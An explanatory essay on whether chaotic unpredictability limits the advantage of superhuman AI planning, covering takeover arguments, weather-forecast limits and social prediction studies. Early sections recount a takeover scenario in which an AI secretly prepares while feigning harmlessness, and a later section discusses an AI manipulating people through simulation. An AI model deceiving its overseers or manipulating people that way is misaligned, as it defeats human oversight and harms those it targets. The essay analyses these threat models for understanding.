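# Whether chaotic unpredictability caps the value of superhuman long-range planning

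## The argument and its two possible conclusions

The chaos argument holds that the world is too unpredictable for anyone to plan far ahead with much success, so an AI with superhuman abilities would plan for the distant future little better than a skilled human does. The argument comes up mainly in the debate over AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity against its will, because many accounts of takeover assume an AI that out-plans its opponents over years. Long-range planning here means choosing actions now for a goal that is years away and depends on many other agents, such as raising a country's income over a generation. Designing a bridge doesn't count, because an engineer can test the design before anyone builds it.

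The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave such planning a prominent place in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). One chapter lists six "cognitive superpowers" that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, gives them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Strategizing is the ability to reach distant goals and overcome opposition. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, so an AI that merely plans better than any living general would not qualify. In his takeover scenario, the AI first improves itself, then prepares in secret, making a robust long-term plan while pretending to be harmless, before acting openly.

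In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (November 2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman dispute one item on Bostrom's list, strategizing. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and parts of science, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone could build an AI with long-term goals. But they argue that a chaotic world brings diminishing returns to extra skill at "three-dimensional chess", meaning elaborate strategies that no human could follow. They think this is more likely true than false, but do not claim to have proved it.

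### How far ahead skill helps

Barak and Edelman illustrate their reasoning with a schematic graph that isn't based on data. The horizontal axis shows how far into the future a prediction reaches. As that distance grows, the uncertainty that no amount of skill can remove also grows. At first, so does the ability needed to predict about as well as anyone could, where ability includes computing power and data. Forecasting next week's weather, for example, takes more ability than forecasting tomorrow's. At some finite distance, the system becomes unpredictable and the required ability drops, because the best remaining forecast comes from a simple rule that anyone can apply, so the most able predictor and a modest one make the same forecast.

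That distance is the prediction horizon, the time after which a forecast of a system does no better than a simple baseline such as the historical average. For weather it is about ten days. Heninger and Johnson (2023) write in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that beyond that point, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from the local climate record. The cause is chaos, in which small differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially, so nobody can predict its later state in detail. Barak and Edelman use the word more loosely than a mathematician would. They assume that companies and countries share a chaotic system's sensitivity to starting conditions, but not that they meet every formal requirement of one.

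They support the graph with advice from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his work on superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts. Tetlock tells would-be superforecasters to skip questions that a rule of thumb can settle and questions that no method can answer, and to spend their effort on the ones in between.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) corrects the right-hand side of the graph. Beyond the horizon, the best forecast may well be a rule of thumb, but finding the right rule and using it well can take a great deal of skill. The skill required therefore need not fall, although the marginal benefit of more intelligence does. The gap between a stronger and a weaker forecaster is widest at intermediate range, because both predict tomorrow well and the distant future badly.

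Years are also a poor unit for the horizontal axis. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but the path of a pinball becomes unpredictable within seconds. Heninger (2023) calculates that an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of the table's disks within 12 bounces. Whether a ten-year plan lies beyond the horizon therefore depends on which facts about those years it relies on.

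### Measuring the room for improvement

To say how close humans are to the best possible forecast, one needs a score. The usual one is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose one forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens and 20% to an event that does not, while another answers 50% both times. Their scores are:

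(0.1² + 0.2²) / 2 = 0.025
(0.5² + 0.5²) / 2 = 0.25

No forecaster can keep scoring a perfect zero on events that remain uncertain. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given all the information anyone could obtain. The best forecast is then 70%, and over many such events it scores on average 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. This is the irreducible error, the error that even the best possible forecaster would have with all the obtainable information. If the best humans score 0.22 on those events, no machine can beat them by more than 0.01.

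This last gap, between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible, is the headroom. AI Impacts illustrate it with three games. Tic-tac-toe has almost none, because most people learn as children how to force a draw. Chess has plenty, as computers have shown since 1997. Planning more than a few bounces ahead in pinball has very little, because it is impossible for everyone. On Bostrom's view, long-range planning resembles chess, while the chaos argument implies that it resembles pinball.

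### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Detailed prediction of a complex system fails beyond some horizon.
2. Human societies are complex systems of this kind.
3. Skilled humans already predict and plan close to the ceiling, the best that anyone could do.
4. The value of a long-range plan depends on long-range prediction.

Therefore superhuman long-range planning adds little to skilled human planning.

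Premise 1 is the most secure, provided that it keeps the word "detailed". Heninger and Johnson point out that the statistics of simple chaotic systems often remain predictable even when the details are not, as with climate and weather. They also say that inherent unpredictability is much harder to prove for messier systems, which include most of the ones people care about. That caution applies to premise 2. Barak and Edelman argue for this premise on the grounds that large social systems contain many agents who are themselves hard to predict, and that economic forecasts seem to lose accuracy further into the future much as weather forecasts do.

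Premise 3 is stronger than anything Barak and Edelman write, but their conclusion needs something close to it. Without it, premises 1, 2 and 4 show only that a ceiling exists, not whether humans are just below it or far below it. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a short reply to arguments of this kind, considers the claims that chaos is common, that plans need prediction, and that chaotic systems defy prediction. It argues that if these claims were enough to rule out an effective superintelligence, they would also rule out effective humans, yet humans plainly do plan. So a defender of the argument has to add that people have already found most of the regularity that exists, without implying that human progress is about to stop.

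Barak and Edelman support that addition with the scores of Swedish men on tests they took when entering the army. Those who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, those who came to run firms of 250 or more employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leading companies and countries, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. This is weak support. AI Impacts notes that any trade-off between intelligence and another useful trait, such as charisma, would produce the same pattern. In the same data, chief executives' scores also rise with the size of the firm. And a comparison among humans provides little evidence about minds far outside the human range.

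Poor human results on distant questions do not settle premise 3 either. If experts hardly beat a simple baseline ten years out, it may be because nobody could do much better or because the experts are bad at forecasting, and both would produce the same Brier scores. Telling them apart requires an estimate of the irreducible error or a forecaster better than the best humans.

Premise 4 is open to a different objection. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* observes that an expert pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where the flippers can control it, rather than forecasting its whole path. If good plans work like that, a planner could benefit from intelligence without predicting any further ahead.

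### Not omniscient, little headroom, no decisive advantage

"Adds little" can mean three different things. It can mean that a superintelligence cannot predict everything, that the best humans already perform nearly as well as anything could, or that an AI would have no advantage decisive enough to overpower human opposition.

The first claim is true, and it implies neither of the others. Another commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* gives the example of an AI that can do whatever 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious people could do, working together, each at 100 times human speed, with trillions of robot bodies around the world. Such an AI could not predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, but it would still outperform humanity at an enormous range of tasks, and it is hard to see who could resist it. The commenter complained that Heninger and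 Johnson had merged omniscience and headroom in one essay. This is a fair criticism of the framing, though they do state that many tasks undoubtedly have ample headroom above humans.

Little headroom in planning does not rule out a decisive advantage either. Strategizing is one of six abilities on Bostrom's list, and an AI that planned no better than a good general might still win through hacking or new weapons. Conversely, headroom could be large and the AI's advantage small if its human opponents had strong AI tools of their own. Barak and Edelman consider such a contest when they compare a firm run by an AI with one whose human chief executive has AI engineers and advisers. AI Impacts doubt that the humans would keep up. They think the argument gives reason to expect a smaller difference in skill than one might have thought, but no reason to expect one close to zero. The evidence Barak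 and Edelman present supports little more than that.

### The two conclusions

People who accept the chaos argument have drawn two conclusions from it. The first is that a superhuman planner is not *necessary* for an AI catastrophe. If superhuman planning adds little, then the danger must come from something else, perhaps the AI's speed, the number of copies running, or the power that people give it. An AI with the foresight of a competent politician would then be nearly as dangerous as one with far more.

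The second conclusion concerns whether any planner, superhuman or not, is *sufficient* for takeover. It holds that no takeover plan, however clever, would be reliable. AI Impacts describe the kind of story it is meant to rebut, in which an AI shut in a box says something that slightly alters its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This starts a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow, which ends in nanofactories that kill everyone. Some event in such a chain will depend on something that no intelligence can predict. AI Impacts add that few people's worries rest on a story like this. *The bullseye framework*, an essay by a computational physicist, reaches a similar conclusion but relies little on chaos. It argues that defeating all of humanity would take several very hard steps, that any AI will have flaws, and that a failed attempt would warn people to tighten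 their defences.

Better planning might make a takeover more likely even if catastrophe is possible without a superhuman planner and no planner can be sure of success. Similarly, smoking greatly raises the risk of lung cancer, although it is neither necessary nor sufficient to cause it.

The two conclusions also draw on different premises. The conclusion that no takeover plan is reliable would follow from premises 1, 2 and 4 alone, if those hold for every plan an AI might choose. How near humans are to the ceiling does not matter here, because the ceiling limits every planner equally. The conclusion that catastrophe needs no superhuman planner depends on the full argument, including premise 3, and is supported only in the sense that if an AI catastrophe happens, superhuman planning will probably not have made the difference. Showing that there is a real danger requires a further premise,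 that ordinary planning combined with an AI's other strengths would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Barak and Edelman do not accept that premise. They expect continued conflict in which every side has advanced AI and no single system dominates.

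## How chaos limits prediction

The first premise of the chaos argument, that detailed prediction fails beyond some horizon, follows from a short piece of mathematics. Imagine two copies of a chaotic system whose starting states differ by a tiny amount ε, which stands for the error in a forecaster's measurement. After a time t they differ by roughly

ε e^(λt)

Here λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which small differences grow. The forecast stays useful until the difference reaches Δ, the largest error the forecaster can tolerate. Setting ε e^(λT) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the time at which that happens:

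T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε)

If Δ is the typical error of the simple baseline, T is the prediction horizon.

The horizon depends on the logarithm of ε, so better measurement extends it only slightly. Making ε ten times smaller adds ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, however good or bad the instruments were. If errors double daily and the starting error is a thousandth of the tolerable error, the forecast lasts about ten days. Extending it to 20 days requires measurements a thousand times more precise than the original ones, and 30 days requires a million times more precise. Heninger and Johnson see signs of this in the history of weather forecasting, where skill has improved roughly linearly. They guess that exponentially more computing power has gone into a problem that gets exponentially harder.

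The formula holds only while the error is small. Growth stops once the two copies differ as much as two states picked at random, which meteorologists call saturation. The mathematics also does not give a value for λ. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1975) noted that the theory guarantees that predictability eventually decays, but does not establish how quickly. The Lyapunov time, 1/λ, varies enormously between systems. AI Impacts put it at less than a second for chaos in neurons, and at probably at least 100,000 years for the slow churning of the Earth's mantle. Chaos in the mantle therefore does not prevent planning for the next century.

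### Twelve bounces

Pinball shows where the exponential growth comes from. Heninger strips the game down to a flat, frictionless table with three round disks at the corners of a triangle. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two of them is at least 5 cm. The ball bounces off the disks without losing speed. The error then grows as follows:

1. A ball usually approaches a disk a little off centre, by a distance b. It strikes the disk at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ.
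2. Two paths that differ by a small distance db strike at slightly different angles. The difference is dθ = db / (R cos θ).
3. A bounce turns each path through 2θ, so the paths leave the disk at an angle of 2dθ to each other.
4. They travel at least the distance L before the next disk, and by then they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is never more than 1, that is at least (2L/R) db, or 5 db.

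Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, grows by a factor of 5¹² in 12 bounces, to 2.4 cm. If one path then hits the centre of a disk, the other misses the disk.

The horizon formula applies with λ = ln 5 per bounce, so a thousandfold better measurement adds ln(1000)/ln(5), or about 4.3, bounces to the forecast. If a player could place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre, the error would reach 2 cm after about three bounces. A thousandfold improvement would extend that to between seven and eight bounces, and a further thousandfold improvement, down to the size of an atom, would extend it to about 12. More precise placement would not help beyond that, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle implies that fixing the ball's position more tightly makes its velocity less certain, and the error in velocity spoils the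 forecast just as fast.

Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras and more precisely machined parts might predict the ball's motion after eight bounces better than people can. So logarithmic returns do not by themselves mean that humans are near the limit of prediction. Someone who starts with crude instruments can multiply the prediction horizon several times over before reaching physical limits, though this requires far greater precision.

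### When better measurement stops helping

In pinball, only quantum uncertainty stops a forecaster from extending the horizon indefinitely by measuring the initial state more precisely. Some systems may have a stricter limit. *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (Lorenz, 1969) proposes that in certain fluids where large and small movements interact, two nearly identical states come to differ as much as two random ones within a fixed time, however small the initial difference.

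The reason is that small things change faster than large ones. A storm system a thousand kilometres wide contains clouds, and the clouds contain eddies. Errors in the position and strength of the storm double in about three days, errors in the clouds sooner, and errors in the eddies sooner still. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a worked example. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts storms well for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes lets the model represent smaller movements, but if errors at that scale grow twice as fast, the gain is only half of seven days. The next halving gains a quarter of seven days, and so on:

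7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Halving the starting error infinitely many times would lengthen the forecast by a total of one week. By contrast, Lorenz's more famous 1963 model has only three equations and no interacting scales, so a small enough starting error allows a forecast of any length.

According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the 1969 argument holds only if errors spread from small scales to larger ones and double faster at smaller scales. Palmer wrote in May 2024 that no one knew whether the Navier–Stokes equations, the exact equations of fluid motion, impose such a barrier to prediction. In *The real butterfly effect*, Palmer, Döring and Seregin (2014) used simulations and operational forecasts to argue that the barrier is real for practical purposes. It applies to disturbances much smaller than a weather system but much larger than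 the motions that viscosity smooths out. They add that the effect is intermittent and that forecasters can often detect in advance when it will matter.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

Weather is the best test of how chaos limits prediction, because forecasters have good equations and plentiful data and can check their forecasts every day. They can now forecast about ten days ahead. The traditional limit of two weeks is longer because it estimates how far ahead they could forecast if they knew the starting state almost perfectly. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to a 1966 report by Charney and colleagues, although people often credit it to Lorenz. Charney's team found that errors doubled every five days in an early global model. Later simulations with more realistic physics raised the estimate only modestly,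 to between 15 and 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, measured the limit in ICON, a German weather model that solves the physical equations. They started groups of five runs from slightly different states of the atmosphere on 26 June 2021. The differences ranged from the full uncertainty in present-day measurements down to 0.1% of it. They counted the days until the runs differed by a quarter of the maximum possible amount.

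Until initial uncertainty fell to about 10% of today's level, each improvement extended the forecast horizon by the same amount, as the horizon formula predicts. Below that level, smaller initial errors grew faster, and the horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact figure depends on the threshold and comes from a single starting date, but the horizon levelled off at every resolution tested, as Lorenz's argument would suggest.

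Vonich and Hakim challenge the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning model that Google DeepMind trained on past weather. They ran forecasts from 732 starting times, two for each day of 2020, using the standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at each time. They then compared each forecast with the next 14 days of weather, adjusted the starting state to reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in such reconstructions. After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had on average 86% less error than the originals, and at least 77% less in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecasts to 32 days of weather instead. Those forecasts stayed above the usual threshold for practical skill until day 27.5, and some skill remained statistically detectable until day 33.

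No forecaster could have made these forecasts at the time, because finding the right starting state required data on the weather of the following weeks. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and present the result as proof that such starting states exist. Even that conclusion is uncertain, because an adjusted starting state can compensate for faults in GraphCast as well as for errors in the data. To check, they gave the 732 adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a model from a different developer. At four days, the adjustments cut GraphCast's error by 62% but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, and some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts got worse. Differences in the inputs the two models accept may explain part of that gap. The forecasts fitted to 14 days of weather stayed better than the originals until nearly day 30, but this is also weak evidence, because such a forecast is close to the truth on day 14 and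 should stay accurate for some time afterwards.

### Do AI weather models miss the butterfly effect?

GraphCast may not even represent the process that is supposed to cause the limit. Selz and Craig gave six AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, the same kind of test as ICON. In the most detailed ICON simulation, the energy of the smallest disturbances grew about 100,000-fold within 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. No AI model reproduced this. In Pangu-Weather and Aurora, tiny errors grew no faster than large ones, so the forecast horizon kept lengthening as the starting error shrank, with no sign of a limit. Other models did show rapid growth, but it came from rounding errors and was unrelated to storms. In two of these models, the growth disappeared when Selz and Craig ran them on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip.

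Selz and Craig think the problem lies in the training data. The AI models learn from reconstructions of past weather whose errors are about a thousand times larger than the smallest disturbances in the test, so the data contain no examples of how such small disturbances grow. This hardly affects everyday forecasting, which starts from errors of that larger size, but it matters a great deal when an AI model is used to find the limit of predictability. For that purpose, Selz and Craig trust the physics-based models more.

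Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer an explanation for why AI models forecast well but miss the rapid growth of small errors. They trained AI models on an artificial system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Models that received only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well, but errors grew about eight times more slowly in these models than in the system itself. When the same kind of network received all the variables at every time step, it reproduced the rapid growth of small errors, but its forecasts were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather shows a similar trade-off. Its four versions step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. As the step shortens, the growth of small errors becomes more realistic, but useful skill drops from 9.3 days to 2.0. Accumulated error may explain part of that drop,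 since the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour version.

If they are right, GraphCast's slow error growth reflects its coarse training data and is poor evidence that the atmosphere is predictable a month ahead. Vonich and Hakim favor the opposite interpretation. Their forecasts matched the real atmosphere, not a simulated one, so they suspect that small-scale errors have only a weak effect on large-scale weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues allow for this possibility, because the standard picture of error growth comes largely from physics-based models with known faults.

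Tests of newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts have not settled the matter. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, compared four of these models with a physics-based system, using 50 forecasts from each. They conclude that the AI models capture the spread of errors to larger scales but poorly reproduce the rapid early growth of small errors. The evidence for this weakness comes mainly from one model, NeuralGCM. In the other three, errors at the scale of a few hundred kilometres were already about as large as they could get, so they could not grow rapidly.

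Roughly two weeks therefore remains the better-supported estimate of the limit for detailed weather forecasts. Pangu-Weather reaches 9.3 days and the hindsight forecasts reached 27.5 on the same measure, so even the most optimistic reading only triples the horizon. That would be a huge advance for farmers and shipping companies, but it would not help a plan that depends on the weather on a particular day five years from now.

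### What stays predictable

Chaos makes the details of a system unpredictable, but much about it can still be predicted. On Heninger's frictionless pinball table, the ball's direction becomes unknowable, but its speed stays constant because the collisions conserve its energy. The range of possible outcomes can also be predictable. Nobody can say how warm Paris will be on a given day next July, but it will not be −20 °C.

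Forecasts of averages remain useful further ahead than daily forecasts. ECMWF, the European weather-forecasting centre, reported in 2015 that its models could predict, several months ahead, monthly sea-surface temperatures linked to El Niño and the number of tropical storms in an ocean basin. They could also predict the Madden–Julian oscillation, a slow pattern of tropical rainfall, about 27 days ahead, a range that had grown by about a day per year since 2004. These results are consistent with the two-week limit, which applies to the weather at particular places and times.

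Forecasters can also estimate how uncertain a particular forecast is by running about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting states and seeing how far they diverge. Palmer describes aid agencies that set a probability threshold in advance and send food, medicine and shelter once the forecast risk of a disaster crosses it, instead of waiting for the disaster.

Heninger and Johnson identify two kinds of system in which even the averages can be unpredictable. In non-stationary chaos, the statistics drift unpredictably, so a long historical record may be a poor guide to the coming decades. In multistable chaos, the system has several long-run patterns of behaviour, and its starting state determines which one it follows. A forecaster who cannot measure that state well enough will not know which averages to use. Some regularities survive even in these systems, such as the way a turbulent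 fluid distributes its energy between large and small movements. They are hard to find, and Heninger and Johnson think that a superintelligence might discover ones that people have missed, though it could not recover the details that chaos has erased.

### Which limits intelligence can relax

A forecast can fail because the instruments are poor, the computer is too small or the theory is wrong. These problems have little to do with chaos, and a more intelligent forecaster could do something about each of them.

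Earthquake prediction is limited partly by measurement. The mantle moves too slowly for its chaos to matter on a human timescale, but as AI Impacts points out, it is hard to measure what is happening inside a fault, and rock breaks quickly once it starts. Better sensors might help, though the breaking itself could still be unpredictable. Weather forecasters could also improve their measurements. Durran and Gingrich (2014) studied simulations of two winter storms in which the largest starting errors were in the broad weather pattern. They suggest that such errors, and not only those that spread up from the smallest scales, may often limit regional forecasts.

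Computing power can also limit prediction. When Vonich and Hakim stored each number in 32 bits, they could usefully fit their forecasts to only about 14 days of weather, because beyond that the adjustments became too fine to represent. With 64 bits, they reached 32 days before the chip ran out of memory.

Lack of understanding is the hardest limit to recognise because it can look like a law of nature. Lorenz and others doubted that anyone could forecast weather by learning from past records alone. One estimate was that this would take about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's AI models rival the best physics-based forecasts after training on about 40 years of data. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the past for a near-exact match to today's atmosphere, whereas neural networks learn general patterns and apply what happened in one region to another. The need for such a long record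 had seemed comparable to the physical limit on prediction, but it applied only to the matching method. The physical limit itself has not changed.

Thermal noise and quantum effects prevent any forecaster from reducing the initial error ε below some minimum, and in a system of the kind Lorenz described in 1969, reducing ε towards that minimum eventually stops helping. Greater intelligence can bring a forecaster up to the limit of prediction but cannot extend it. Scientists can estimate this limit for weather because they have equations to simulate, but they lack such equations for most of what a long-range planner cares about. Chaos is less of an obstacle to influencing a system through repeated nudges than to forecasting it.

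### Chaos in the brain

The human brain was the topic most relevant to takeover in Heninger and Johnson's 2023 investigation for AI Impacts. An AI that could predict exactly how a person would respond to any sentence could choose its words to control that person. Heninger and Johnson collected evidence that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in the sense organs can all behave chaotically, although each can also behave regularly under other conditions. The evidence is less clear for the whole brain. Electrical recordings from the scalp are unpredictable, but researchers can seldom tell chaos from noise in them, except in unusual states such as an epileptic seizure.

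AI Impacts argue that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original's detailed activity within about a second. If so, an AI could not manipulate a person by simulating them, testing thousands of messages on the simulation and sending the one that works. Beyond that first second, rules of thumb about how people behave may predict better than a neuron-by-neuron model, just as the climate record predicts distant weather better than a detailed simulation does. Heninger and Johnson conclude that precise, long-term control of a person would be harder than some accounts of superintelligence assume. They do not claim that people are unpredictable in every respect, since some behaviour may depend on parts of the brain that are not chaotic, or on statistics that stay stable.

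A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay on the forum LessWrong replied that people manipulate each other all the time without being superintelligent. This is a strong objection to any general reassurance based on chaos. A fraudster who sends the same message to 100,000 people only needs to know that some will answer, and a salesman can watch a customer's face and adjust his pitch. The fraudster relies on averages and the salesman on quick reactions, both of which chaos leaves largely intact. AI Impacts suggests that the ceiling on persuasion may still be fairly low and proposes checking how far the most effective human brainwashing has ever gone, but it had not done so at the time of writing.

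Another commenter took more limited comfort from the argument. If chaos in a person's mind makes the effect of any single intervention fade, a manipulator has to keep intervening, and some time out of its reach might be enough to end its influence. This assumes that the effects do fade, but time away would not undo a contract the person had already signed or a password they had already handed over.

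## Whether societies are unpredictable in the same way

Premise 2 of the chaos argument applies results about fluids and pinballs to companies and countries. No theorem supports that step, and nobody has equations for simulating a country. Even the sensitivity to starting conditions that Barak and Edelman assume needs evidence.

The most direct evidence would come from running the same society several times from the same start. Without that, researchers can test whether forecasters with good data still do badly, whether models of interacting people become chaotic, and how fast real forecasts lose accuracy over the years. Bad forecasts alone are little evidence of chaos, because randomness, missing survey questions or too few examples to learn from can also cause them.

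### A world that keeps growing

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, objected in a comment on Barak and Edelman's essay that they had misapplied chaos theory. Many chaotic systems stay within a bounded range of states. Wherever such a system starts, the probabilities of its later states settle into one fixed pattern, the stationary distribution, and from then on knowing the starting state no longer helps a forecaster. But wealth and technology have kept growing without settling, and their physical limits are far away. Kosoy concluded that AI has ample room to plan further ahead than people can.

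Kosoy's objection removes one reason for thinking that long-range plans must fail, but it doesn't show that they can succeed. Every early advantage eventually disappears in a system that settles, but it may last in one that grows. If one economy grows by 5% a year and another by 4%, the ratio of the first to the second rises by a factor of 1.6 in 50 years, and slumps that hit both equally don't change that. But a growing system can still be unpredictable. If a quantity drifts upwards with a random shock each year, it never settles, and the error in forecasting it keeps increasing the further ahead the forecast is.

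Barak replied that such a system has one part that keeps changing but follows a fairly simple baseline, such as a growth trend, and a chaotic part that amounts to noise in the long run. He added that complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise than simple ones, and cited theorems about Boolean functions, which turn a string of yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer.

Suppose each input is equally likely to be yes or no, and a forecaster misreads each one 5% of the time. If a rule copies a single input, the forecaster predicts its result correctly 95% of the time. If the result depends on whether the number of yeses among 20 inputs is odd or even, the forecaster is wrong whenever they misread an odd number of inputs, so they are right only (1 + 0.9²⁰)/2 of the time, or about 56%. A plan that depends on the exact combination of 20 facts is fragile in much the same way.

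However, a majority vote over thousands of inputs with the same error rate is right about 86% of the time, so using a lot of information is not fragile in itself. Barak also leaves open who finds the baseline. A rule can be simple and robust but hard to discover, as AI Impacts pointed out about rules of thumb. The reply is a good reason to distrust strategies with many branches, but not a reason to think that people already have the best simple rules.

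Kosoy found Barak's claim suspect unless he could make it more rigorous. She answered that many processes run at once on different timescales, so a planner can start with the slow ones and fit the faster ones to them. A government might begin with how its population will age over 40 years, choose pension rules to suit, and leave each year's budget until later. Such a planner would not need to forecast every detail, though Kosoy had only begun to formalise the idea. It also requires that fast events mostly don't affect the slow processes. That condition fails in the fluids Lorenz described in 1969, where errors spread from eddies to whole storms. In politics, an assassination can start a war that alters a population for generations. Whether enough slow social processes are unaffected by fast ones is an empirical question, and the exchange ended without evidence on it.

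### Songs and posts

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the Music Lab, a website that is the closest anyone has come to rerunning history. Between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people, most of them recruited from a site for teenagers, visited it to hear and download 48 songs by unknown bands. The site sent a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where they could also see how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song, with every count starting at zero.

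The researchers ran the experiment twice with different participants, with about 700 people in each world each time. The songs appeared in a random order in the first run and with the most downloaded first in the second. They measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in a world, and its unpredictability by the average difference in that share across all pairs of worlds.

In both runs, the eight worlds differed from each other more than random halves of the independent group did, and they differed even more when the site ranked songs by popularity. The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly and the ones it liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

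Salganik and colleagues go slightly too far when they conclude that such markets have inherent limits on prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". The worlds contained different people, who were alike only on average and arrived in a different order. Someone who knew every visitor's taste and time of arrival might have predicted each world well. The limit applies to a forecaster who knows the songs and the population but not the individuals, which is about as much as a record company could hope to know.

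The result also differs from chaos because the markets settled, whereas the details of the weather never do. Early downloads attracted later ones until each market reached one of many possible rankings, and the gaps between worlds had roughly levelled off by the end. A forecaster who waits a little can therefore do much better. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) applies this idea to content that people share on social networks. It reports strong results in predicting how much further a post will spread after it has reached a certain size.

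Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, call this approach "peeking". They set it aside because nobody can use a forecast made after launch to decide what to launch. Instead, they tried to predict how often a Twitter post would be shared, using only information available before anyone had shared it. Their data covered 852 million posts from February 2015. They trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last week.

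They scored forecasts by R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains. A forecast that always gives the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Forecasts based on content alone scored below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, brought the score to nearly 0.2, and adding the average success of the user's last 200 posts raised it to 0.42. On a subset of 183 million posts with complete information, the best score was 0.48. The user's past success alone did almost as well as all the information combined.

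To estimate how much of the remaining error anyone could remove, the researchers simulated eight billion cascades on an artificial network of seven million users. Each user who received a post passed it on to each neighbour with a fixed probability that depended on how infectious the post was. A forecaster who knew each post's exact infectiousness and which user had started it scored 0.93 if all posts were equally infectious. If infectiousness varied by just 15% around a typical value, the score fell to 0.60, probably because more infectious posts have larger and more variable outcomes. Small errors in judging infectiousness lowered the score further.

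Martin and colleagues infer that the practical limit on prediction is not far above what they achieved. Their simulation is weak support for this, because its users pass posts on at random by design, so it cannot show whether real users' choices are random or merely unknown. The models also used coarse labels, such as a post's topic and website, and the researchers accept that better information might help. The stronger evidence is that adding many facts about users and content improved predictions only slightly over those made from a single number.

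### The lives of families

Social scientists ran a similar test on individual lives. The Fragile Families study has followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. In 2017, its organisers challenged other researchers to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and whether the child's main carer had lost a job. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) report the results in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. The 160 teams that made valid entries received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine. They also received the age-15 outcomes for half of the families to train their models. The organisers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

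The best entries reached an R² of about 0.2 for grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A model with four variables was only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, plus an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

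This looks like the far right of Barak and Edelman's graph, where a skilled forecaster does no better than a simple rule. Whether it is depends on where the error came from. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023), in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, divide it into two parts. If Y is the outcome, X the recorded facts, f(X) the prediction and m(X) the true average outcome among everyone with the same recorded facts, then on average

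(Y − f(X))² = (Y − m(X))² + (m(X) − f(X))²

The first term on the right is the variation among children whose records are identical. Lundberg's team call it irreducible because no method can remove it using those records alone, although more or better information could reduce it. The second term is learning error, which shrinks with more examples or better theory.

To see what the records had missed, the team held 114 interviews with 40 of the families, choosing many children whose grades were far from the best entry's prediction. Each family's main interviewer knew neither the grade nor the prediction. One girl's schoolwork collapsed after her father died. A boy with a predicted average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 reported 1.75 because he had attended online school that term from the basement, where he played video games. Both events happened after the years the records covered.

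Other surprises came from facts that the survey could have recorded earlier. A girl with a predicted average of 3.04 reached 3.75 with the help of her grandparents, an aunt and an elderly neighbour. Another, whose average was 1.25 instead of the predicted 2.71, had said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother. That was the lowest answer available, and it did not convey how violent and frightening her home was. The interviews uncovered no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall.

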